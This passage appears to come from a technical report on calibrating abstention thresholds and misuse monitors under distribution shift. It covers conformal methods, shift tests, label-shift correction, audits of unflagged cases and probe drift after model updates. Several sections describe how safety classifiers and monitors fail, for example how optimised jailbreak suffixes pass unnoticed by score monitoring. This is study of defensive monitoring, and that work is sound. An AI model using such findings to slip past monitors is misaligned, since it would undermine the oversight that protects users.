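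The model's own probability did badly because the same probability corresponded to different accuracy in different domains. Answers given a probability of 0.6 were right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time elsewhere, so any single threshold is too strict for SQuAD or too lenient for the other questions. The calibrator could partly tell the domains apart by passage length. Without that feature, the share of questions it could answer at 80% accuracy fell from 56.1% to 51.7%. When all the test questions came from one domain, the calibrator did almost no better than the model's own probability.

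Training the calibrator on known data helped most when that data resembled the unknown data. TriviaQA and SearchQA both use snippets from web pages, and training on either one helped with the other. No data set helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. If developers can get labelled examples from the target data, they should use them to train the question-answering model, which worked better than using them to train a calibrator.

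Kamath and colleagues measured these shares at whichever threshold gave 80% or 90% accuracy on the test questions, which an operator can't find without target labels. The experiment therefore shows that the calibrator produces a better score, but not that a threshold chosen on the known data set would give the same accuracy on the unknown one.

### Moving a threshold between data sets

More recent studies have fixed the threshold on one data set and tested it on another. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, set thresholds so that, with 95% confidence, at most 10% of a model's answers would be wrong. When they chose the threshold on ARC, a set of school science questions, Llama-3.1-8B answered 69.5% of other ARC questions. When they chose it on MMLU-Pro, a harder test, Llama answered only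 28.8% of ARC questions, and two other small models answered none.

They also applied thresholds from NQ Open to TriviaQA, both sets of factual questions, and the models answered nothing. They conclude that thresholds don't transfer between such tasks. But the models also answered nothing when the thresholds came from 500 labelled TriviaQA questions, so the change of data set can't be the main reason.

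A threshold that is too permissive is more dangerous than one that is too strict. Salem and colleagues set a threshold for Qwen3-4B with an ordinary prompt, then switched to a prompt that asked the model to reason step by step. The share of questions the model answered fell from 87% to 67%, but 20.3% of its answers were wrong, twice the limit. Setting a new threshold using examples with the new prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7% and the share of questions answered to 36%.

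Error rates can also exceed the limit when a larger share of the questions are hard. Salem and colleagues set thresholds on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard ARC questions, then tested them on a set that was half hard questions. Qwen's error rate exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials, up from 11% with the original mix. Its average error rate was still 9.9%, so most of these failures were probably small. Using separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions kept errors under the limit in every trial. These difficulty levels were based on Qwen's own confidence. When they were based on another model's confidence instead, a single threshold still failed in 31% of trials.

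Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that when an abstention rule is tuned on one dataset and used on another, the kind of error depends on which dataset was used for tuning. He asked twelve versions of small open models whether their own answers were correct, and used labelled questions to convert their replies into probabilities. The models were to answer only when this probability exceeded 75%. When the conversions were learned on TriviaQA, the models answered 29% of the questions in PopQA, which covers both famous and obscure subjects, and fewer than 75% of those answers were right. They would have scored better by always abstaining. When the conversions were learned on PopQA, the models abstained too often on TriviaQA. Both errors would be expected if the models knew less about PopQA's subjects.

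Some thresholds transfer better to new data. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) studies models that make the uncertain parts of a long answer vaguer. Thresholds chosen on LongFact, a test of factual accuracy in long answers, kept errors roughly in line with their targets on a similar test, FactScore, but the trade-off between accuracy and specificity was worse than on LongFact.

F1 is also a poor guide to whether a threshold has transferred, because it partly reflects how common the errors are, as in Fomin's comparison of sources. *HalluScan* (2026) took thresholds for detecting made-up answers from one domain and applied them in another. Made-up answers were 93% of the total in science and 2.5% in common-sense questions. Thresholds from domains with many made-up answers had an F1 of 0.06 on common-sense questions, close to the 0.05 that a detector would get by flagging every answer.

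### Fixing a threshold with stand-in shifts

Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, used known unfamiliar data to set the threshold as well. They studied language models that choose from a list of options, as a program might when sorting customer messages. They trained a risk score on familiar tasks and two stand-ins for unfamiliar data (science questions and emotions in text), using the model's confidence, its margin between the top two options and the number of options. They then chose a threshold on the same kinds of data, aiming for errors in at most 10% of the cases the model answered.

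They then tested it in nine shifted conditions not used for tuning, such as bank customers' queries with 77 possible labels, changes in how common each label was, and reordered options. They ran each condition with three random seeds, for a total of 27 tests per model.

| Score and threshold | Qwen3-0.6B: answered | Qwen3-0.6B: tests over 10% errors | Qwen3-4B: answered | Qwen3-4B: tests over 10% errors |
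|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest option probability, pooled data | 43.4% | 15 | 55.5% | 5 |
| Learned score, pooled data | 37.9% | 5 | 55.8% | 3 |
| Learned score, stricter of two thresholds | 35.0% | 3 | 52.0% | 2 |

"Pooled data" means one threshold set on the familiar and stand-in data together. For the last row, the researchers set a separate threshold on each and used the stricter one. This reduced failures but lowered coverage by three or four points. They noticed the improvement only after seeing the results and say it still needs confirming. The 27 tests also reuse the same questions across seeds, so the counts are less certain than they look. Saeed and colleagues give no guarantee for shifts they have not sampled, and instead report how often the limit failed.

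A threshold can't help if the model's most confident answers are wrong. On bank queries and financial tweets, the smaller model got 30% to 60% wrong even among the 5% of cases where it was most confident. A strict enough threshold would make it abstain on everything, so the developer would need a different score or a better model.

Abstaining on anything unfamiliar would not have solved this. When Saeed and colleagues used each input's distance from the familiar data as the score, it barely distinguished wrong answers from right ones (AUROC 0.54 for the smaller model and 0.50 for the larger). Some unfamiliar tasks were easy, and some familiar-looking questions were hard. Kamath and colleagues also rejected abstaining on every unfamiliar question, because their model got many of them right.

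A modest number of target labels is often enough to set an abstention threshold. Salem and colleagues found that Llama answered none of the ARC questions when the threshold was set with 25 labelled questions, 28% with 50, 56% with 100 and 70% with 500. The 25 labels were fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% error limit at 95% confidence. Labels for abstention are also easier to collect than labels for misuse, since every answered question is either right or wrong and there is no need to wait for an attacker.

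### Stating the threshold in the prompt

Letting the model apply the threshold itself would be simpler, as in the test instruction from *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. According to that paper, the ideal penalty for a mistake depends on the problem, the application and the users. Stating the threshold adjusts the model's behavior to how serious errors are, but the model still needs an accurate estimate of how likely it is to be right.

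Moon found that the stated threshold had little effect on how often small open models abstained. At a threshold of 75%, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that instruction in the prompt, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the models abstained slightly less at the higher threshold. The threshold still had little effect when Moon gave the models the probability that their answer was correct. Larger models may do better. Moon reports that four frontier models in an earlier test abstained more as the threshold rose, although they would have scored higher at 75% and 90% by always abstaining.

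Training can make a model respond to a stated confidence target, but earlier attempts had failed. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trace these failures to a common step in reinforcement learning, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. The model tries a question several times, and each try's value is its reward minus the average reward, divided by that standard deviation. Suppose six of eight tries are correct and earn 1 point each. Each of the two mistakes loses 1 point with a target of 50% and 9 points with a target of 90%. After the division, correct tries have a value of 0.58 and mistakes −1.73 in both cases, so the model can't learn from these rewards that a mistake is worse when the target is 90%.

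He and colleagues removed the division and gradually reduced the largest penalties to keep training stable. They trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics and HotpotQA, then tested it on eight benchmarks, including some on other subjects. As the stated target accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, the model declined more questions (from about 19% to 49%), and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. That is nine points short of the 90% target, so an operator cannot assume the model will achieve the accuracy they specify.

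Whether a model trained to abstain does so can also depend on the wording of the prompt. Moon trained a model to abstain at stated thresholds of 50% and 90% and tested it at 75%, where it answered 1% of questions. When he also asked it to reply in a few words, it answered more than 93%. Developers who train a model to abstain should test it with different prompts as well as different questions.

### Asking during a task

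An agent has to decide many times during a task whether to ask for help. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) uses 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five necessary pieces of information removed. Agents could ask a simulated person for the missing information, but often couldn't notice it was missing until they had started work. The test covered four models from early 2026.

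With all the information, the models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks and 67% to 85% of the programming tasks within three attempts. When they had to ask for what was missing, they solved 5% to 39% of the database tasks and 1% to 9% of the programming tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14% of the gaps in the database tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 59% of the gaps, but nearly two thirds of its questions were irrelevant. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and 11% when it saw only the task description. A rule that uses only the initial prompt to decide whether to ask would therefore miss most of the cases where the model needs to ask.

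### Simulating the need for help

Before release, the developers of an agent may have no target tasks and no expert to practise with. Danesh and colleagues try to choose a rule for asking for help by recreating the situation with what they have. A novice agent works on a task, and at each step the rule decides whether the novice or an expert acts. Each expert step carries a penalty of α times the average reward per step that the expert earns when working alone, where α is between 0 and 1.

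Suppose the expert alone would earn 10 points in 50 steps, or 0.2 per step, and the novice alone would earn 4. A rule that calls the expert for 20 well-chosen steps would earn 9, before any deduction for using the expert.

| Cost of help, α | Novice alone | Expert for 20 steps | Expert for all 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 8.6 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 |

The agent should hand over the whole task when the penalty for asking for help is low, and ask selectively when it is high. Because this penalty, α, will vary between users, Danesh and colleagues judge each rule by its average performance over a range of α.

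They choose the threshold as follows.

1. Train the novice on the training tasks until it does well.
2. Train a weakened novice on the same tasks, with half as much training, or with 10 demonstrations instead of 100 for robot tasks.
3. Check that the weakened novice does roughly as badly on the training tasks as the real novice does on the target tasks.
4. Let the weakened novice attempt the training tasks 64 times and record its confidence at each step. Take the lowest score, the highest and every tenth percentile between them as candidate thresholds.
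5. Try each of these 11 thresholds on the training tasks, with the weakened novice as the novice and the fully trained novice as the expert.
6. Use the threshold that earns the most, after paying for help, with the real novice and expert.

The simulation needs target tasks only for the check in step 3. It also measures how useful help is, which an ordinary validation set of right and wrong answers does not.

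### How well the simulation worked

Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods in 19 environments, with more than 2,600 rules in total. The environments were three simple grid mazes, 11 video games and five robot tasks. The target tasks had larger mazes, harder levels or unfamiliar objects.

In 14 of the 19 environments, the best practical method used the simulation. The alternatives were three fixed rules: always ask, never ask, and toss a coin at each step. This comparison is weak because the 13 methods that used the simulation had many more chances to come first than the three fixed rules.

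A better test compares the simulation with an oracle that chooses the threshold by trying it on the target tasks with the real expert. For the best method in each environment, using the oracle made little difference except in two games, bossfight and coinrun, so the simulation usually chose good thresholds for these methods. But comparing only the best methods favours the simulation, because a method is less likely to come out best if the simulation chose its threshold badly.

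Danesh and colleagues found more room for improvement in the rules themselves. They used reinforcement learning to train a rule directly on the target tasks with the expert present, and it did substantially better than the best practical method in 10 of the 19 environments. No single threshold on confidence can express a rule such as "ask at ledges but not on flat ground".

Asking for help at random, with a fixed probability tuned in the simulation, did surprisingly well. It beat more sophisticated methods in several environments, and no method came first in more than three. One likely advantage is that its rate of asking doesn't change with the conditions. An agent that asks on 30% of steps in the simulation also asks on 30% after release, whereas a confidence threshold that produces 30% in the simulation could produce 5% or 80% if the scores shift. Random asking is also a useful baseline,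 because a confidence score that does no better at the same rate of asking isn't useful for deciding when to ask.

The results are less informative about environments where the simulation is a poor match. Danesh and colleagues excluded environments where they could not build a suitable weakened novice, and report that the method did badly in many of them. Even in the 19 that remained, the match could be loose: the weakened novice had to earn at most half of what the real novice earned on the training tasks, but could earn up to five times what the real novice earned on the target tasks.

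Checking the match also requires knowing how well the novice does in the target conditions, which developers often don't know before release. A small trial could provide an estimate. But if the developer can also label the trial's steps or bring in an expert, setting the threshold directly on the trial data may work better. The simulation is most useful when a developer knows roughly how often the novice fails but hasn't seen how it behaves with help.

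Matching the failure rate also doesn't ensure that the agents fail in the same way. A half-trained agent may hesitate because it hasn't learned what to do, while a fully trained agent in new conditions may confidently do the wrong thing. A threshold that catches the hesitation would miss the confident mistake. The experts were also simulated agents with a fixed cost, whereas human experts differ in skill and respond more slowly when many agents ask at once.

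### An agent that asks too late

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) gives an earlier, detailed example of confident failure in the game CoinRun. The researchers trained an agent on levels where a coin always lay at the far right, then put the coin in random places. The agent had learned to run right instead of to collect the coin, so it often jumped over the coin and carried on to the wall.

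The researchers let the agent ask an expert agent for the next move when its own confidence was low. They set the thresholds at percentiles of its confidence on the training levels. A threshold at the 20th percentile, for example, would have made it ask on 20% of training steps. On the new levels it asked at almost exactly the same rate. Its overall confidence had therefore hardly changed, and an operator watching unlabelled confidence scores would have seen no sign of a problem.

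Asking for help increased the number of coins the agent collected with all five confidence measures. But the agent asked mostly at the far right wall, after it had already passed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of a level. Asking at random worked significantly better for the same number of requests, probably because some requests came early enough for the expert to guide the agent to the coin.

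Trinh and colleagues also tried an anomaly detector trained on what the agent saw in the training levels. It did better than the confidence measures, especially when it used the agent's internal features, but only about as well as asking for help at random. They found no link between its requests and the appearance of the misplaced coin.

To see what a good rule would do, they trained two on the new levels with the expert available. Both far outperformed the other methods. The rule given the game's image asked for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The rule given only the agent's internal features asked more often when the coin was absent (13.4%) than when it was present (6.1%), and tended to ask near ledges, where coins often lay. This suggests that the agent's internal features did not represent the coin. Changing the threshold on a score built from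 those features would change how often the agent asked, but would not make it ask specifically when the coin was visible.

Developers can look for this problem by recording how many requests for help the agent makes and when each one comes during a task. If most requests come after the mistake, developers need a score that uses information the agent has ignored, or a rule that makes the agent ask at set points before it does anything it can't undo.

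## Correcting the threshold after release

After release, scores from the target conditions arrive at once and labels arrive slowly. An operator can use both to replace a threshold based on stand-ins:

1. Record every case's score, whether or not it raised an alarm, along with the threshold and the versions of the model and detector. Keep a random sample of inputs so that a new model can process them again.
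2. Compare recent scores with a reference set from the time of tuning.
3. If they differ, find out what changed and recompute the threshold.
4. Label a random sample of cases, including some that raised no alarm.
5. Try the new threshold in shadow deployment, then ask whoever has authority over the setting to approve it.

It is tempting to store only the alarms, but then nobody can work out later how many more a lower threshold would have raised.

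### Testing for a shift

A common test uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of recent and reference scores:

$$D = \max_s \left|F_{\text{recent}}(s) - F_{\text{reference}}(s)\right|.$$

If 5% of reference scores and 15% of recent scores are above 1.645, *D* is at least 0.10. The test needs no labels.

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested this on two small classifiers, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, and two language models, Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) and ShieldGemma (9 billion). Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of one new kind: paraphrases of harmful requests, harmful requests in Singlish, harmful passages inside long harmless texts, public jailbreaks, or harmful requests with a suffix optimised to fool a classifier. Leong ran each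 combination of classifier, new prompt kind and window size with 20 random seeds. There were two window sizes, giving 800 runs in total. Leong set the alarm level for each classifier and window size using 50 streams of harmless prompts.

All 800 runs eventually raised an alarm, and Leong counted 694 of them (86.8%) as valid detections. In the other 106, the alarm came before the new prompts began, or a matching stream of harmless prompts also raised one. With a window of 100 scores, valid detections took 39.7 prompts on average. The delay depended on both the classifier and the kind of shift. Paraphrases took 28 prompts to detect with DeBERTa and 86 with ShieldGemma, but optimised suffixes took 37 with DeBERTa and 28 with ShieldGemma.

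This was an easy test, because the traffic changed from harmless to mostly harmful in a single step. Many of the long texts were also cut off before the harmful passage, so the harmless text around it triggered the alarms there. When Leong simulated traffic with a constant share of harmful prompts, the KS test detected at least 80% of streams only if that share was at least 20%. CUSUM, a test that adds up small deviations over time, reached the same detection rate with a 4% share, but took about 930 prompts.

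Longer windows help detect slow changes. If benign scores follow N(0,1) and harmful scores N(2.5,1), a rise in harmful traffic from 1% to 5% gives a *D* of only about 0.03. With 100 scores in each set, chance alone produces a *D* of 0.19 or more about 5% of the time. With 10,000 in each, that figure falls to 0.019, so the rise would be detectable.

Ordinary variety among users can also trigger the test. When Leong replaced the harmless prompts with a mixture from five sources, including code and creative writing, the KS test's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Using a representative mixture to set the alarm level lowered the rate to 2.6%. CUSUM's false-alarm rate rose to 100% in one run of this experiment but hardly changed in another, and Leong could not reconcile the two results.

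The test is worst at detecting attacks that succeed. Leong also streamed 22 prompts whose suffixes had caused DeBERTa to misclassify them as safe, and monitoring DeBERTa's scores failed to detect them in 38 of 40 runs. Most of these prompts scored like ordinary safe ones, so the distribution of scores barely changed.

### When the inputs have changed

Suppose users start sending longer prompts, and the operator has old benign calibration cases but few new ones. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to reweight the old cases. Their weight *w*(*x*) is the same ratio as in importance-weighted validation, the frequency of input *x* in the target conditions divided by its frequency in the source. For a monitor with a false-alarm budget α, the method takes the lowest threshold *t* at which

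$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,s_i>t} w(x_i) + w(x)}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} w(x_i) + w(x)} \le \alpha,$$

where *s*<sub>*i*</sub> is the score of calibration case *i* and *x* is the new input. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary conformal rule, (*k* + 1)/(*m* + 1) ≤ α.

A calibration set might contain 1,000 benign prompts, half of them short with a weight of 0.4 each and half long with a weight of 1.6 each. At a 5% budget, the unweighted threshold is the 50th-highest score. If 40 of the 49 scores above it belong to long prompts, the weighted share for a new long prompt is (40 × 1.6 + 9 × 0.4 + 1.6)/1,001.6, or 6.9%, which is over budget. The threshold has to rise until the weights above it total at most 48.5. If 29 of the top 34 scores belong to long prompts and the 35th does too, the new threshold is the 35th-highest score.

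Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on noise measurements from aircraft wing sections, using intervals meant to contain 90% of the true values. After they changed the mix of inputs, ordinary intervals contained 82.2% and weighted intervals contained 90.8%. The share for weighted intervals varied more from trial to trial because reweighting reduces the effective sample size. They also used the true weights, and an operator would have to estimate those weights.

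The new input's own weight can prevent a monitor from flagging it. Suppose only 10 of the 1,000 calibration prompts are long, but 80% of target prompts are. Each long prompt then has a weight of 80, so a new long prompt accounts for 80/1,080, or 7.4%, of the total weight. That alone exceeds a 5% false-alarm budget, so no threshold meets the budget. The monitor avoids false alarms on long prompts only by never flagging them, even though they are the inputs that the calibration data cover worst. An operator should send such cases to another check.

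Raw traffic includes attacks, which can also distort the weights. If attackers send many security questions, benign security questions in the calibration set gain weight. These questions tend to score high, so the threshold rises and the monitor misses more of the attacks.

Leong tried to use weighted conformal prediction to repair classifiers after a shift. The system gave each prompt a set of possible labels and abstained unless the set contained exactly one. The set was supposed to include the true label 90% of the time, a rate called coverage. On paraphrased prompts, coverage fell from 91% to 39.5% for DeBERTa, and reweighting raised it to 78.5%. For Llama Guard, coverage fell from 89% to 17.5%, and reweighting raised it only to 19%.

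The reweighting had failed without warning for every classifier except DeBERTa. Leong estimated the weights by training a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones by their internal features. With thousands of features and only a few hundred prompts, this second classifier could separate the two groups perfectly. Every calibration case therefore looked nothing like the new traffic and received the minimum weight of 0.1. Because the weights were all equal, the reweighting changed almost nothing. The effective sample size was 300 out of 300, which an operator could easily mistake for success.

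Compressing the features to 32 dimensions before estimating the weights raised coverage on public jailbreaks from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. At 128 dimensions, the weights collapsed again for both. Leong did not test this fix on the other shifts or measure how often the repaired systems abstained, which matters because a system that always abstains by listing both labels has perfect coverage. The method's mathematical guarantee did not apply, because the calibration prompts were all harmless and the new ones were all harmful.

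### When the base rate has changed

When only the base rate changes, a threshold based on costs has to change with it. If a classifier gives a case the probability *p* of being harmful, and the base rate has gone from π to π′, the corrected probability is

$$p' = \frac{\frac{\pi'}{\pi}\,p}{\frac{\pi'}{\pi}\,p + \frac{1-\pi'}{1-\pi}\,(1-p)}.$$

This is Elkan's correction written with probabilities instead of odds. Usually nobody knows π′. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, estimate it from unlabelled cases. They correct every probability using the current estimate of π′, take the average of the corrected probabilities as the next estimate, and repeat.

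Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and benign cases gives 180 of 1,000 new cases a 90% probability of harm and the rest 10%. The average, 24.4%, is the first estimate of the new base rate. Correcting the original probabilities for that base rate lowers the average to 16.2%. Correcting them again using 16.2% lowers it to 13.2%, and with further rounds the estimate settles at 10%. At that base rate, a case that the classifier scored at 90% has only a 50% chance of being harmful.

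Saerens and colleagues tested this with a neural network trained on two equally common artificial classes. When one class made up 10% of the new data, they estimated its share at 14.7% on average. Using this estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, and using the true share would have raised it to 94.0%. They tested no share below 10% in this experiment. An error of nearly five percentage points would be far too large for misuse that makes up 1% of traffic.

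Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, use only the classifier's decisions, so its probabilities don't have to be accurate. For a monitor with detection rate *d*, false-positive rate *f* and alarm rate *a*, their method reduces to

$$\pi' = \frac{a-f}{d-f}.$$

If *d* is 80%, *f* is 5% and the monitor flags 8% of traffic, then 4% of traffic is harmful. The method fails if *d* and *f* are equal, because alarms then carry no information. When harm is rare, a small error in *f* can also distort the estimate. Suppose the true base rate is 1% but the false-positive rate has risen unnoticed to 6%. The monitor flags 6.7% of traffic, and the formula gives a base rate of 2.3%. An operator should therefore measure the false-positive rate again on recent benign cases before using the formula.

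### Why a constant alarm rate can hide harm

Review teams have fixed capacity, so operators may be tempted to adjust the threshold until the number of alarms returns to normal. The table shows what happens per 10,000 cases if harmful traffic rises from 1% to 5%, assuming benign scores follow N(0,1) and harmful scores follow N(2.5,1).

| | Harmful cases | Alarms | Harmful cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
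| Before the rise, threshold 2.33 | 100 | 156 | 43 |
| After, same threshold | 500 | 380 | 215 |
| After, threshold raised to 3.05 | 500 | 156 | 354 |

Reviewers see the same number of alarms as before, but misses rise eightfold. The detection rate falls from 57% to 29% as harm becomes more common. If a miss and a false alarm are each as bad as before, the best threshold would go down, not up.

Lipton and colleagues give the example of a model that normally predicts pneumonia in 0.1% of patients but suddenly predicts it in 5%. They suspect the real share is even higher, because the model was trained when pneumonia was rare. A clinic that recalibrated the model every week to flag 0.1% of patients would have erased this evidence of an outbreak.

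An operator can instead hold the false-positive rate constant, using cases that reviewers have confirmed as benign. If there are too many alarms to read, reviewers can take a random sample or start with the highest scores, while the operator keeps counting how many cases exceed the old threshold.

### Reviewing cases that raised no alarm

If reviewers look only at alarms, they learn how many are false but almost nothing about misses. Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that checking only positive results makes a test's detection rate look too high and its ability to identify healthy patients look too low.

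*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them; 75 of these have a biopsy, which finds the disease in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds the disease in 5. Among patients who have a biopsy, the scan detects 50 of 55 cases, or 91%.

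The correction applies the rate found in each group to the whole group. Write *N*<sub>+</sub> and *N*<sub>−</sub> for the numbers of flagged and unflagged cases, and *r*<sub>+</sub> and *r*<sub>−</sub> for the share of reviewed cases in each group that are harmful. Then

$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{N_+ r_+}{N_+ r_+ + N_- r_-}.$$

For the scans, this is (100 × 50/75)/(100 × 50/75 + 400 × 5/40), or 57%. The formula works only if nothing except the test result influences who gets checked. An operator can ensure this by choosing cases for review at random within each group. User complaints and press reports don't meet this condition because they reveal only certain kinds of misses.

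The correction removes the bias, but the corrected estimate can still be very uncertain. If only one instead of two of the 40 patients with normal scans had the disease, the estimate would rise from 77% to 87%. In Cronin and Vickers's simulations of 5,000 patients, of whom 10% were checked, the corrected AUROC usually fell between 0.58 and 0.86 when the true value was 0.75.

Misuse monitors face a harder version of this problem. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 sessions are harmful, and a monitor with a 5% false-positive rate catches 800 of them. The other 200 are spread among 94,250 unflagged sessions. A random audit of 1,000 unflagged sessions finds two misses on average, and has a 12% chance of finding none. Each miss in the audit represents about 94 among all unflagged sessions, so the estimated detection rate is 100% if the audit finds no misses, 89% if it finds one, 81% if it finds two and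 63% if it finds five. Finding 20 misses would require labeling roughly 9,400 unflagged sessions. The standard error would then be about a fifth of the estimated total number of misses.

Auditing more heavily just below the threshold makes the estimated number of misses only slightly more precise. Suppose the threshold is 1.645 and the operator splits the 1,000 labels equally between unflagged sessions that score above 1 and those that score below 1. With each group weighted by its true size, the standard error of the estimate falls by about 13%. The remaining uncertainty comes mostly from low-scoring sessions. A successful new attack would also score low, so the operator can't leave these sessions out of the audit.

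Labelling mistakes can also inflate the estimated number of misses. Only 0.2% of unflagged sessions in this example are harmful, so a reviewer who wrongly labels 0.2% of the benign ones as harmful would double the estimate. A second reviewer should therefore read every apparent miss.

### Adjusting the threshold after every label

Where labels keep arriving, an operator can adjust the threshold continuously. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a simple rule for this. Suppose the operator is willing to miss a share α of harmful cases. They set the threshold so that a share α<sub>*t*</sub> of recent harmful scores fall below it, starting at or near α. When the next harmful case comes to light, err<sub>*t*</sub> is 1 if the monitor missed it and 0 if it caught it, and the update is

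$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

Gibbs and Candès used a step size γ of 0.005. With that value and α at 5%, a miss lowers α<sub>*t*</sub> by 0.475 percentage points, which lowers the threshold. A catch raises α<sub>*t*</sub> by 0.025 points, so 19 catches cancel one miss. A larger γ adapts faster but makes the threshold fluctuate more.

Write *M*<sub>*T*</sub> for the number of misses among the first *T* harmful cases. Gibbs and Candès's guarantee limits how far this number can be from its target, α*T*:

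$$|M_T - \alpha T| \le 1 + \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\; 1-\alpha_1)}{\gamma}.$$

The right-hand side does not grow with *T*, so the miss rate approaches α in the long run. This holds for any sequence of cases, however the data change. If α<sub>*t*</sub> falls below zero, the monitor flags everything and so cannot miss until α<sub>*t*</sub> recovers. If α<sub>*t*</sub> starts at 5%, 11 misses in a row push it below zero. The monitor then flags all traffic until it has caught nine more harmful cases, which takes about 900 cases if 1% of traffic is harmful.

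Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on forecasts of stock volatility. They chose four stocks because a fixed setting had clearly failed on them. The adaptive intervals stayed close to their 90% target over two-year windows for all four. The fixed setting did badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

The long-run guarantee gives little reassurance if a single miss could be catastrophic. With these settings, the right-hand side is 191, so after 1,000 harmful cases the monitor could have missed as many as 241 instead of 50. Every miss also counts equally, whether it is a rude joke or a working recipe for a weapon, and all the misses could come in the same week. The rule also loosens the threshold after a run of catches, because it is designed to keep the miss rate at 5% rather than as low as possible. After 100 catches in a row, α<sub>*t*</sub> has risen from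 5% to 7.5%. An operator can prevent this by capping the threshold.

A stricter method would keep the number of misses within budget at all times. Liu (2026), in *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction*, notes that even a perfectly calibrated system will sometimes exceed its running budget by chance. At a 5% limit, a monitor that must never exceed it has to flag everything until the twentieth harmful case, since a single miss among the first 19 would break the limit. Liu proved that some extra caution is unavoidable even with perfect knowledge of the score distribution. The total extra size of the prediction sets grows at least like log *T* if the operator measures it only at one date fixed in advance. It grows like *T*<sup>1/3</sup> if the expected extra size must stay low at every date up to *T*.

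Even this hard limit on misses allows one in 20. When no miss is acceptable, developers have to set the threshold according to the harm a miss would cause. That may mean blocking most requests in a dangerous area, as Anthropic did with biology when it launched Fable 5.

Late labels weaken the guarantee further. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, studied the rule when each label arrives τ steps late:

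$$\alpha_{t+\tau} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

This splits the cases into τ interleaved sequences, each learning only from its own labels. With τ at 10, for example, case 11 uses the result of case 1, and case 12 uses that of case 2. Applying the earlier bound to each sequence multiplies the permitted excess by τ, so a delay of ten harmful cases allows up to 1,910 extra misses instead of 191. In El Halabi and Brandt's simulations, the effect of a delay often depended on how long past errors remained informative; labels that take a month to arrive, for instance, will do little against an attack that lasts a week.

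Delay can also make the threshold overshoot. As *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) explains, a system may make several more predictions before anyone sees the effect of an update. Some labels never arrive, because tracking every prediction until its outcome is known can take too much storage and monitoring. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) addresses this problem.

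Missing labels are the biggest obstacle to using adaptive conformal inference for misuse monitoring. If nobody discovers a miss, err<sub>*t*</sub> does not include it, and the monitor adapts to a record of mostly catches. The threshold then drifts upwards and causes more misses. The method is better suited to an abstention rule for questions whose answers soon become known.

### After a model update

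An update to the model can change a probe's scores even if users behave as before. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested how often this ruins a probe. Duan trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests the model should refuse. Duan then updated the models in up to twelve ways and tested the unchanged probes on the new activations. With six layers and five random seeds, this gave 2,520 combinations.

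Some of the updates quantised the model, which means storing its numbers less precisely to save memory. The others used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. Developers can keep these weights separate or merge them into the model. They can also train them on top of a quantised model, a method called QLoRA.

| Update | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC fell below 0.70 |
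|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The drop in AUROC also depended on what the probe detected. It was at least 0.05 in 57% of combinations for personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusal. Two of the fine-tuning runs taught the models to remove personal information, which may partly explain why that probe had the highest rate.

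Detection at a strict threshold could fall sharply even when AUROC changed little. For high-stakes situations, the median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but detection at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 11.7 percentage points. Detection at a fixed false-positive rate is normally calculated with a threshold reset after the update. An old threshold may do worse, as in Shire and Kim's study, where the false-positive rate rose fifteenfold while AUROC hardly changed. The threshold therefore also needs to be rechecked after quantisation, even though quantisation left nearly all of Duan's probes intact as measured by AUROC.

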